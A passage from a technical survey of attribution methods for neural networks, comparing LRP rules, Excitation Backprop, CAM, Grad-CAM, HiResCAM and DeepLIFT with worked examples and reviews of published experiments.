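The modified gradient of Ancona and colleagues changes only the factors at the activation functions, so it cannot express the z⁺-rule, which also drops the negative weights. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* can represent this rule because it uses a matrix of relevance shares for each layer and multiplies these matrices together, as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. It then examines how large the scores can get when the output's relevance is set to 1.

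For LRP-αβ with α = 1 + β, the positive scores at the input of an n-layer network add up to at most

2^(n−1)·(1 + β)^n

and the negative scores to no less than −2^(n−1)·β·(1 + β)^(n−1). For one layer with β = 1, the limits are 2 and −1. The running network's scores of 7, 1 and −3 out of 5 respect them, with 1.6 on the positive side and −0.6 on the negative. If β = 0, every score lies between 0 and 1, however deep the network is. LRP-γ has a similar bound, provided γ is large enough that the negative contributions to a neuron never exceed √γ times the positive ones.

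The αβ limits don't depend on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which can be enormous. However, the range between the two αβ limits is about 10^30 for 50 layers and β = 1, so the result is useful mainly for β = 0. The comparison with the gradient also partly reflects a difference in units. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the gradient and the output by 10, but leaves LRP-0's shares of the output unchanged. Those shares become large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Under LRP-0, a ReLU neuron that receives contributions of 1 and −0.99 passes 100 times its relevance to the first input and −99 times to the second, while the z⁺-rule would pass all of its relevance to the first.

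The bounds matter because people often average heatmaps over noisy or recoloured copies of an image, and the number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows with the square of the range. The paper tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by averaging over two separate sets of copies and measuring the distance between the averages. On the image classifier ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per set, the typical distance for Gradient × Input was 337 times as large as for β = 0 and 52 times as large as for β = 1. Most of this difference was due to scale, and the ratios fell to 5.4 and 2.4 after the averages were brought to the same length. On a transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny, LRP-γ did worse than Gradient × Input by this normalized measure.

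The z⁺-rule settles faster than the gradient in these tests, but a heatmap that gave every pixel an equal share would settle faster still. The paper links the absence of weights from its bound to the finding that LRP heatmaps change little when a network's parameters are randomized. If that is right, the z⁺-rule's stability and its failure in the randomization test have the same cause, and a user who chooses the rule to avoid the gradient's noise gets a heatmap that depends less on the network.

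## Excitation Backprop

Excitation Backprop also uses the z⁺-rule, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at it without a Taylor expansion in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They wanted to locate objects in photographs by finding the part of the image that a classifier associates with a word such as "elephant".

Zhang and colleagues started from the Selective Tuning model, a theory of human visual attention. In that model, the neurons in each layer compete, from the top layer down, and each one either wins or loses, so the resulting map has only two values. Their method makes the competition random, which gives each neuron a probability of winning.

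### A random walk from the output to the input

The process is a random walk that begins at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. From neuron k it can only move along connections with positive weights, which Zhang and colleagues call excitatory. The probability of moving from neuron k to neuron j is

P(j | k) = a_j·w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺

The weight measures how much neuron k responds to the feature that neuron j detects, and the activation measures how strongly that feature is present. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it:

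P_j = Σ_k P(j | k)·P_k

One backward pass computes these probabilities exactly, so there is no need to simulate any walks.

In the running network at (2, 1), h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes 3, so the walk moves to h1 with probability 0.4 and to h2 with probability 0.6. From h1 it can only go to x1, because x2 has a negative weight. From h2 it goes to each input with probability 0.5. The walk therefore ends at x1 with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and at x2 with probability 0.3.

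Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to study what a classifier had learned. For a family photograph and the tag "father", the map was strongest on the child. They took this as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on the presence of a child when it predicts "father".

### Why this is the z⁺-rule

The transition probability P(j | k) is the fraction of neuron k's relevance that the z⁺-rule gives to neuron j. Suppose that R_k = f(x)·P_k for every neuron k in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the probability is 1. One layer down, the z⁺-rule gives

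R_j = Σ_k P(j | k)·R_k = f(x)·Σ_k P(j | k)·P_k = f(x)·P_j

so the same relation holds there, and by repetition in every layer below. Excitation Backprop is the z⁺-rule with the relevance scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying (0.7, 0.3) by the output of 5 gives (3.5, 1.5), the z⁺-rule's scores.

Samek and Müller were therefore right that LRP can express Excitation Backprop. But Zhang and colleagues list LRP among the methods that Excitation Backprop outperforms at locating objects. Since Excitation Backprop is itself an LRP rule, they must have compared it with a different LRP rule or with a map taken from a different layer.

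### Conditions for the identity

Excitation Backprop requires non-negative activations. At the input (−1, 2), h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, and Zhang and colleagues' formula would give x1 a "probability" of −1/3 and x2 one of 4/3. They therefore stop the backward pass before the pixel layer, where subtracting the average colour produces negative values. DTD continues to the pixels but switches to the z^B-rule there.

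For activation functions with a negative minimum, such as tanh, Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the activations so that none is negative. (Their printed formula adds the minimum, −1 for tanh, where it has to subtract it.)

The two methods also differ when a bias is positive. Zhang and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, whereas *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) includes its positive part in the formula for LRP-α1β0. For max(0, x1 + 2·x2 + 1) at (2, 1), Excitation Backprop gives each input one half, while the LRP formula gives each input two fifths and the bias one fifth. Arras and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, but the equivalence is exact only if no bias is positive.

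A positive bias can end the walk early. The neuron max(0, 3 − x1) outputs 2 at x1 = 1 but has no excitatory connection, so Zhang and colleagues set all of its transition probabilities to zero. The probability that reached it is lost, and the total falls below 1. DTD prevents this by requiring biases to be zero or negative.

The output must also be positive for the scaled relevances to have the same sign as the probabilities. A negative output makes every z⁺ relevance negative, while the probabilities remain positive.

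### Why the upper layers lose their influence

Excitation Backprop and the z⁺-rule share a weakness caused by the matrices of relevance shares that the backward pass multiplies together. Each matrix has one column for each upper neuron. Under the z⁺-rule, the entries are nonnegative and each column sums to 1, so every layer averages the columns of the layer below it, which makes them more alike.

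Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons, and the matrix that passes relevance from each layer to the one below has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, relevance that starts at the first neuron is split 0.6 to 0.4, and relevance that starts at the second is split 0.4 to 0.6, so the first lower neuron's share differs by 0.2 between the two starting points. After four layers, the splits are 0.5008 to 0.4992 and 0.4992 to 0.5008, and the difference is only 0.0016.

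The table compares this with a matrix whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Each of its columns also adds up to 1, so it conserves relevance equally well.

| Layers | Difference with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | Difference with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 81 |

Negative shares, which LRP-0 allows, can preserve the influence of the upper layers, but they can also make the scores very large.

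*When Explanations Lie* proves the general result that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the sequence approaches a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, so the relevance put in at the top can change only the overall size or sign of the map at the bottom, not its pattern.

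Conservation doesn't prevent this. When every column adds up to 1, the map's overall size equals the output. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" were 8 and 4, a fully converged rule would produce two maps that differ only in strength, with the "cat" map twice as strong. People usually rescale heatmaps to a common range before displaying them, which removes that difference too.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite depth, but a real network has a finite number of layers. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects to only a small patch of the layer below. If the patches do not overlap, convergence happens separately at each location. So we cannot determine from the theorem alone how much influence the upper layers of a particular network still have.

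### Measurements of the convergence

*When Explanations Lie* measures this on 200 validation images per network. The networks are VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the converging methods, including the z⁺-rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

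The second was the weight-randomization test, which started with the last layer and moved down. The converging methods still produced similar maps after some convolutional layers were randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z⁺ map, so the comparison also included the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.

The third test is the most direct, because it does not depend on what a good heatmap should look like. It replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both down, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. LRP-α1β0 was among the fastest to converge. Even in the six-layer network, its median similarity was above 0.999999.

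In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already noticed that the maps for different classes look almost identical on the same image. They applied the z⁺-rule, with the z^B-rule in the first layer, to three ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they compared by eye the maps for the three most likely classes and a random group of ten other classes.

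They instead attributed the pattern to which ReLU units are active and which inputs max-pooling selects, both of which are the same for every class. *When Explanations Lie* rejects this explanation. LRP-0 also passes relevance only through active units, yet it does not converge. The two rules differ in the sign of the shares, which fits the rank-one account better.

### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

The z⁺-rule does surprisingly well on a benchmark with known answers, given how much information it seems to lose. Arras and colleagues created the benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated images of geometric objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the benchmark records which pixels belong to the sphere. It has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each and roughly 140,000 questions, of which 39,761 concern a single object.

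Arras and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on a relation network, an architecture that compares pairs of image locations. The network answered 98.2 percent of the single-object questions correctly. For those correct answers, they measured what fraction of the heatmap's total score lay on the object the question asked about.

The best method was LRP with the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers and the z^B-rule in the first layer, as DTD recommends. On average, it placed 0.85 of the total on the right object. Excitation Backprop, implemented as LRP-α1β0 in every layer, reached 0.80, and Gradient × Input reached 0.43.

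These numbers are not shares of the network's output. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of each method, and for this measure the best way to combine the colour channels involved squaring the scores. Squaring favours maps that already have a few high values. In the running example, it would raise x1's share from 70 to 84 percent.

Arras and colleagues suggested that the rank-one effect might predominate only in networks with very many layers. The result for the six-layer network is evidence against that. But different architectures can converge at different rates, so Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment. Their relation network was 93.47 percent accurate on the general question set, compared with 93.3 percent for the original.

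They compared 1,000 maps in three versions: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind, and one for the correct answer to a different question. The relevance moved to other objects when the question was different, but did not visibly change when the answer was wrong.

Sixt and Landgraf attribute the difference to the architecture. The relation network adds a representation of the question to every pair of image locations, before the layers that compute the answer. Training aligns the two representations, so locations that match the question produce higher activations. Because the z⁺-rule multiplies by activations, its map can show the right object even if no information from the last layers reaches it.

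Both findings can be correct, because the benchmark tests whether a map shows where the relevant object is, while the replication tests whether the map depends on the answer. However, comparing the maps for two answers is not decisive on its own. If the question is about a shape, the evidence for "cube" and for "sphere" is on the same object, so we would expect similar maps.

Arras and colleagues make a related point about image classifiers. The network detects the same features whatever class one asks about, and only the last layer weighs them differently. They therefore consider sensitivity to the class a "slightly overstated goal" for networks trained to recognize one object per image. This explains some of the similarity but probably not all of it, because LRP-0 gives clearly different maps for different classes in the same kind of network. (Some of LRP-0's variation may be gradient noise.)

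Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the explanation would not reflect the change.

### Contrastive maps

Zhang and colleagues found that their map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra in the same photograph. To correct this, they constructed an artificial "non-elephant" output by reversing the sign of every weight into the "elephant" output. They subtracted this output's map from the original and set negative values to zero. In their example, the resulting map highlighted the elephant much more clearly.

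The running network's output has only positive weights, so reversing their signs leaves no positive weights for the walk to follow. Suppose the network has a second output, y′ = 4·h1 − h2, which is 1 at (2, 1). Its ordinary map is (1, 0), because only h1 has a positive weight. The reversed output, −4·h1 + h2, sends the walk only through h2 and has the map (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from the ordinary map gives (0.5, −0.5), and setting the negative entry to zero gives the final map, (0.5, 0).

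Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to LRP in two versions. The first reverses the weights, as above. The second passes the explained score down through all the other classes and subtracts the resulting map. Here the only other class is y, whose map is (0.7, 0.3), so the difference is (0.3, −0.3). Setting the negative value to zero gives a final map of (0.3, 0).

Neither version conserves relevance. The two maps have equal totals, so their difference adds up to zero whatever the output is. After the negative scores are removed, the rest add up to half the total absolute difference between the maps. In the example this is 0.5 or 0.3, although the output is 1, so the scores can only rank the pixels.

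Gu and colleagues report that their maps did better than ordinary LRP in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the named object. This is good evidence that the maps locate objects better, but weaker evidence that they explain the network better. A correct explanation would fail this test if the network had actually used the background, which Samek and Müller note can happen.

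Subtraction does not stop the convergence either. In the four-layer example, subtracting one starting neuron's map from the other's leaves 0.0016 and −0.0016. After rescaling, this remainder looks as strong as any other heatmap. *When Explanations Lie* reports that contrastive LRP gives results similar to the small difference between the cat and dog maps. It also reports that contrastive Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to class because the subtraction introduces negative entries in the last layer, but predicts that this benefit will disappear in networks with more fully connected layers.

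### Different rules for different layers

Another remedy is to avoid the z⁺-rule in the fully connected layers, where it does the most harm. These layers mix information from the whole image, so convergence there affects the whole map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) recommend a composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ, for example the z⁺-rule, in the convolutional ones. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that this made the maps sensitive to the class.

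For y′, LRP-0 in the upper layer gives h1 a relevance of 4 and h2 a relevance of −3. The z⁺-rule in the lower layer then gives x1 a score of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and x2 a score of −1.5, which add up to the output of 1. A composite conserves relevance whenever each of its rules does, counting any relevance assigned to biases, but its scores can be negative. If LRP-ε replaces LRP-0, the composite also loses some relevance.

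The improvement depends on the architecture. On VGG-16, *When Explanations Lie* finds that composite maps change when the weights are randomized, but mostly in how bright each region is. The fine structure within a region stays the same because the z⁺-rule converges in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to scaling a fixed map on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8.

The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages over all locations before its single fully connected layer, so LRP-0 passes the same gradient vector to every location. The last convolutional layers work on only a 7-by-7 grid, where a few overlapping 3-by-3 filters can mix information from the whole image.

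The CLEVR-XAI results do not favour composites either. Arras and colleagues found that using LRP-ε in the last three layers was at best as good as using the z⁺-rule throughout the hidden layers, and that using LRP-ε in all fully connected layers was consistently worse. But their benchmark only measures whether a rule finds the right object, so a rule would not score higher for correctly showing which evidence supports "cube" over "sphere".

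### Later evidence on class sensitivity

Recent work has not overturned the 2019 finding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists modified backpropagation rules among the choices that commonly lead to failed sanity checks. Its example is guided backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so this is only indirect evidence about the z⁺-rule.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also starts from the fact that several modified backward passes fail the randomization test. It proposes that the resulting maps represent the input information used in a decision, not how much each input contributed.

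On that reading, the 0.7 for x1 in the running network indicates that the network uses x1, and it would be a mistake to treat it as 70 percent of the output. The same paper notes that modified backward passes have helped people find spurious correlations, which is compatible with these passes being insensitive to the class. A fully converged map could still show the watermark on a horse photograph, but it would show it just as strongly for the class "boat".

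## CAM and Grad-CAM

Under the z⁺-rule, the upper layers lose influence as relevance passes down through a deep network. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead stops at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to locate objects with a network trained with image labels but no object positions.

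### Feature maps and global average pooling

A convolutional layer moves a small filter of weights across the image and computes an activation at each position. The activations from one filter form a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each map has 14 by 14 positions.

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean, and one linear layer, which computes the class scores from these means. If A_kp is the activation of map k at position p, and Z is the number of positions, the score of a class is

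S = Σ_k w_k·F_k,  with F_k = (1/Z)·Σ_p A_kp

where w_k is the weight from map k to that class. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. CAM gives position p the score

M_p = Σ_k w_k·A_kp

Suppose two maps with four positions each, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), have weights 2 and −1. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is 2 − 1 = 1. The CAM scores are 2·(4, 0, 0, 0) − (0, 2, 2, 0) = (8, −2, −2, 0).

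### CAM as LRP-0

LRP-0 reaches the same positions in two steps. In the linear layer, the first mean receives a relevance of 2 and the second −1. Each mean is a sum of four activations with a weight of 1/4 each, so its relevance splits in proportion to the activations. The first map's 2 goes entirely to the first position, and the second map's −1 splits equally between the second and third. Adding the two maps gives (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0), which sums to the class score of 1.

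The CAM scores are exactly four times as large. In general,

R_p = Σ_k (A_kp / (Z·F_k))·w_k·F_k = (1/Z)·Σ_k w_k·A_kp = M_p/Z

The mean F_k cancels, much as the activation does in the proof that LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input. The factor Z does not affect the heatmap, because people rescale the scores before displaying them. It also disappears in the notation of Zhou and colleagues, who write the pooling as a sum instead of an average.

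CAM is therefore a conserving propagation rule for the top of the network, up to a constant. The rule is LRP-0 rather than the z⁺-rule, which would leave out the second map and give (1, 0, 0, 0).

CAM adds up the contributions of the feature maps at each position, so it loses the separate contributions that LRP-0 keeps. LRP-0 assigns a relevance to every activation, which lets it continue to the layer below. If one map contributes 3 at some position and another contributes −3, CAM gives that position a score of zero, while LRP-0 would pass both amounts down, possibly to different pixels.

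The maps located objects well for a network trained without position labels. On the ImageNet localization test, the best version used some heuristics to choose the bounding boxes and had a top-5 error of 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for an AlexNet trained on object positions. But Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from networks such as AlexNet and VGG and retrain the networks, which usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

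### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed the need for retraining in *Grad-CAM*. They replaced the weight w_k with the gradient of the class score, averaged over the positions of map k:

α_k = (1/Z)·Σ_p ∂S/∂A_kp

G_p = max(0, Σ_k α_k·A_kp)

Any differentiable network has such a gradient, so the method also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

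In the example, the derivative of the score is 2/4 = 0.5 for every activation in the first map and −0.25 for every activation in the second, so averaging leaves these values unchanged. The weighted sum is (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0), which matches LRP-0 without any extra factor. On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM agrees with LRP-0 before its final ReLU. On other networks, the averaging can also change the scores, and Grad-CAM enlarges the map to image size instead of propagating the scores through the lower layers.

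### The final ReLU

The ReLU turns the example map into (2, 0, 0, 0), which sums to 2 although the class score is 1. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap whether the class score was 2 with no evidence against the class, or lower because there was some evidence against it.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes. Without it, the top-1 localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. This is a good reason to keep the ReLU when finding objects, but a weaker one when explaining a score. Samek and Müller suggest that coarse highlights may be enough for ordinary users, while developers may need all available information, including negative evidence.

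The same experiment also shows that localization accuracy is a poor measure of how well a map explains a prediction. Taking the absolute value of the gradients lowered the localization error slightly, to 58.19 percent, even though it counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. In the example, this change would give (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not fully capture whether a map distinguishes between classes, since most ImageNet images contain only one class.

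### Averaging over positions

Many classifiers have no global average pooling and can weight the same feature differently at different positions. For example, a single map with two positions might have activations (2, 2) and weights (3, −1). The score is then 6 − 2 = 4, and LRP-0 gives (6, −2). Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1 and gives (2, 2).

Both results sum to 4, so Grad-CAM conserves relevance here. But it gives half of the total to a position that lowered the score.

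The sums agree only because the two activations are equal. With activations (3, 1), the score is 8 and LRP-0 gives (9, −1), while Grad-CAM gives (3, 1), which sums to 4. A variant called XGrad-CAM, which Cai (2025) reviews in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, chooses a different coefficient for each map:

(mean of gradient times activation) / (mean activation)

In this case the coefficient is 4/2 = 2 and the map is (6, 2). The total is correct again, but the second position still has the wrong sign.

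For a single map, one can write XGrad-CAM as a propagation rule that divides relevance in proportion to activation times average weight. This rule meets both conditions, since it is conserving and local. Deep Taylor decomposition still rules it out in general because, like the flat rule, it can assign relevance to a position with zero weight.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) notes that Grad-CAM can likewise give a dummy feature a score when the gradient varies over positions. The paper's alternative averages gradients along a path from a background signal to the actual feature maps and keeps a separate score for each position.

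### A network that cannot see part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) deliberately built networks with such zero weights. They first analyzed a small network with random weights, whose single linear layer ignored the lower half of the feature maps. They proved that, with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the ignored half.

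This result is partly due to the final ReLU. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected score before the ReLU is zero. The theorem therefore does not establish how a trained network behaves.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. In its first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero all the weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the feature maps, so the bottom 24 percent of the image could not affect the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 percent. They then made test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part.

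Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted much of the lower part of these images. Because the network cannot use the invisible strip, any positive score there is an error, regardless of how a good heatmap should look. However, the mask is an extreme case, and the experiment does not show how large the errors are in ordinary networks.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020) propose a simple correction in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

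H_p = Σ_k (∂S/∂A_kp)·A_kp

For the map with activations (2, 2) and weights (3, −1), this gives (6, −2), as LRP-0 does. Draelos and Carin still apply a ReLU for display.

They prove that HiResCAM is faithful for a network that ends in one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. In such a network the class score is

S = Σ_k Σ_p w_kp·A_kp + b

The gradient with respect to A_kp is the weight w_kp, so HiResCAM's score at position p is the sum of w_kp A_kp over the maps k. These scores add up to S − b. If we set all activations at one position to zero, the class score falls by exactly that position's HiResCAM score. This is the same attribution method used for linear models, applied to feature maps instead of input features.

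Draelos and Carin do not extend the guarantee to networks with several fully connected layers. HiResCAM is Gradient × Input with the feature maps as the input, so it is still the same as LRP-0 in these networks if all the layers above the feature maps are linear, ReLU or max-pooling layers.

We can illustrate the difference with the running network by treating x1 and x2 as two positions of one feature map and the rest of the network as the classifier. At (2, 1), HiResCAM gives the same scores as LRP-0, 6 and 0, and the 6 no longer equals the effect of removing x1, which is 4. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of (3, 0) to 1.5 and gives scores of 3 and 1.5, so x2 receives relevance even though its gradient is zero.

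Cai justifies HiResCAM differently, on the grounds that its scores are the Shapley values of the positions when one replaces the upper network with its first-order Taylor expansion at the actual feature maps. This adds little, because the Shapley values of a linear function are its terms. For the actual network in the running example, with absent inputs set to zero, the Shapley values are 4.5 and 0.5 instead of 6 and 0.

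Cai also develops a second-order version, ShapleyCAM, and reports that it usually gave more accurate explanations in tests on 12 ImageNet networks with six metrics. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's raw class score are zero inside a linear region. In such a network, the second-order correction can therefore matter only if the explained score includes another nonlinearity, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, and Cai's proposed score includes one.

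One argument for averaging is that, as Cai points out, gradients can be noisy or close to zero in deep networks, while the activations reliably preserve the layout of the image. Averaging keeps more of that layout but may assign relevance to the wrong positions. It may help if the goal is a stable picture of the object, but in a network with a single fully connected layer the gradients are the weights themselves, so there is no noise to remove.

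### Upsampling instead of propagation

Enlarging a 14-by-14 map to 224 by 224 pixels spreads each score over a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. This assumes that each activation depends on the pixels in the corresponding patch. Convolutional networks roughly preserve positions, but an activation in a late layer can depend on a much larger part of the image than that patch.

The classifier in the masked VGG-16 uses only the upper 5 of the 14 feature-map rows, which cover roughly the top 36 percent of the image after enlargement. The pixels that can influence those rows cover roughly the top 76 percent. So even a map that is correct for the feature maps can leave out pixels that the network used. Propagating relevance through the lower layers could reach these pixels and distinguish those that raised an activation from those that lowered it.

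Upsampling can conserve the total score. For example, copying each of four scores to four pixels multiplies the sum by 4, and dividing each copy by 4 restores it. But the weights of the lower layers don't affect how upsampling spreads the scores over the pixels. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), which evaluates both LRP and Grad-CAM, uses bilinear interpolation to give Grad-CAM a score for every pixel, so its results for Grad-CAM depend on the interpolation as well as the method.

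Stopping at a late layer also has advantages. Draelos and Carin note that Grad-CAM passed an earlier set of randomization tests that Gradient × Input failed. They attribute that failure to multiplying by the raw image, which HiResCAM avoids.

### Experiments on Grad-CAM and its alternatives

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with contrastive Excitation Backprop, which subtracts two z⁺ maps. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localization error of 56.51 percent, compared with 70.92 percent for the contrastive method. They also changed the pointing game so that a method could reject a class that was not in the image. On this version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent and the contrastive method scored 60.30 percent.

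A third test, which bears more directly on explanation, masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.220 for the contrastive method. The difference is small and both correlations are low, so this is weak evidence that either map reflects what the network used.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that ended in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, since the two methods would otherwise have agreed. The distance between each heatmap and the locations the model used was always 0 for HiResCAM and averaged between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. The zero follows from the proof, so the distances only measure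 how far Grad-CAM is from HiResCAM.

Grad-CAM outlined objects more accurately than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with the true outline was 31.8 percent on the ResNet variant, against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM, and 29.4 against 28.9 percent on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap should never be used to judge explanations, because a network may have recognized an object by its surroundings, such as a train by its tracks.

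They also collected 3,750 ratings from 42 crowd workers, who saw pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations. For most classes, the workers more often rated the Grad-CAM map as larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71 percent of answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight as larger and 14 percent rated HiResCAM's as larger, but for potted plants the figures were 22 and 68 percent. People who choose the better-looking map will therefore often choose the one further from the network's computation.

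For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor looking at the Grad-CAM map might mistakenly conclude that the network relied on the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also warns that Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant locations. That paper's three-dimensional version of Grad-CAM averages the gradient over depth as well as height and width.

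### Which architectures allow the recasting

The table compares the methods with LRP-0 at the chosen feature maps, before any ReLU or upsampling. Biases are counted as inputs, and LRP-0's relevances are summed over the maps at each position.

| Layers above the feature maps | CAM | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | LRP-0 times Z | LRP-0 | LRP-0 |
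| One fully connected layer, no pooling | not defined | LRP-0 | differs if weights vary over positions |
| Several fully connected ReLU layers | not defined | LRP-0 | differs if gradients vary over positions |
| Layers with sigmoid or GELU units | not defined | generally differs | generally differs |

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets belong in the first row, but only for the last convolutional layer. On these networks, agreement between Grad-CAM and LRP-0 at that layer provides no independent evidence. At earlier layers the gradient can vary over positions, and Grad-CAM is then at best an approximation of LRP-0. The error at position p is

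Σ_k (α_k − ∂S/∂A_kp)·A_kp

This is small if the gradient is nearly uniform wherever a map is active. If the gradient changes sign across a map, as with the weights (3, −1), treating Grad-CAM as LRP-0 is wrong.

With global max pooling, LRP-0 would send all of a map's relevance to the position with the highest activation, while CAM's formula would still spread it over every active position. Zhou and colleagues measured a top-5 localization error of 45.26 percent for a network with max pooling and 43.00 percent for one with average pooling. They suggest that average pooling encourages a network to respond to the whole object, while max pooling encourages it to respond to a single distinctive part.

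Grad-CAM is not generally equivalent to LRP-0 on VGG-16, because the network has several fully connected layers, but it can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent. This improvement is evidence, independent of the heatmaps, that the network had relied on gender cues. For this purpose, the heatmaps needed only to highlight roughly the right part of the image.

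People also use HiResCAM on models that its faithfulness proof does not cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses it to explain how Faster R-CNN, an object detector, detects animals in aerial photographs, because averaging over positions blurs small animals. But Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies each one, so its class score is not the single weighted sum of the feature maps that the proof requires.

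## DeepLIFT

On a ReLU network, LRP-0, Gradient × Input and HiResCAM all depend on the slope of the network at the actual input. DeepLIFT adds a second input, the reference, and explains the difference between the two outputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe its current version in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

### Saturation and thresholds

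The gradient at a single point can miss an input's effect entirely, a problem called saturation. In the network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), so Gradient × Input gives both inputs zero, although the output would be 0 if both were 0. Removing one input at a time does not reveal their effect either, because the other keeps the output at 1.

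The slope can also jump, and the score jumps with it. When x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output of the unit max(0, x − 10) rises from 0 to 0.1. The Gradient × Input score for x rises from 0 to 10.1, and the score for the bias falls from 0 to −10.

### Multipliers and summation-to-delta

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on a reference input x̄. The user chooses x̄ to represent a neutral or default case, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits. Δ denotes the difference between an actual value and its reference value.

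For a neuron t and the lower neurons that determine it, the contributions C_i have to satisfy

Σ_i C_i = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is a form of conservation in which the scores of the input features add up to f(x) − f(x̄) instead of f(x).

A multiplier is a contribution per unit of change:

m = C_i / Δx_i

It resembles a derivative, but over a finite step. Multipliers also combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If x_i feeds several hidden neurons h_j, and these feed t, then

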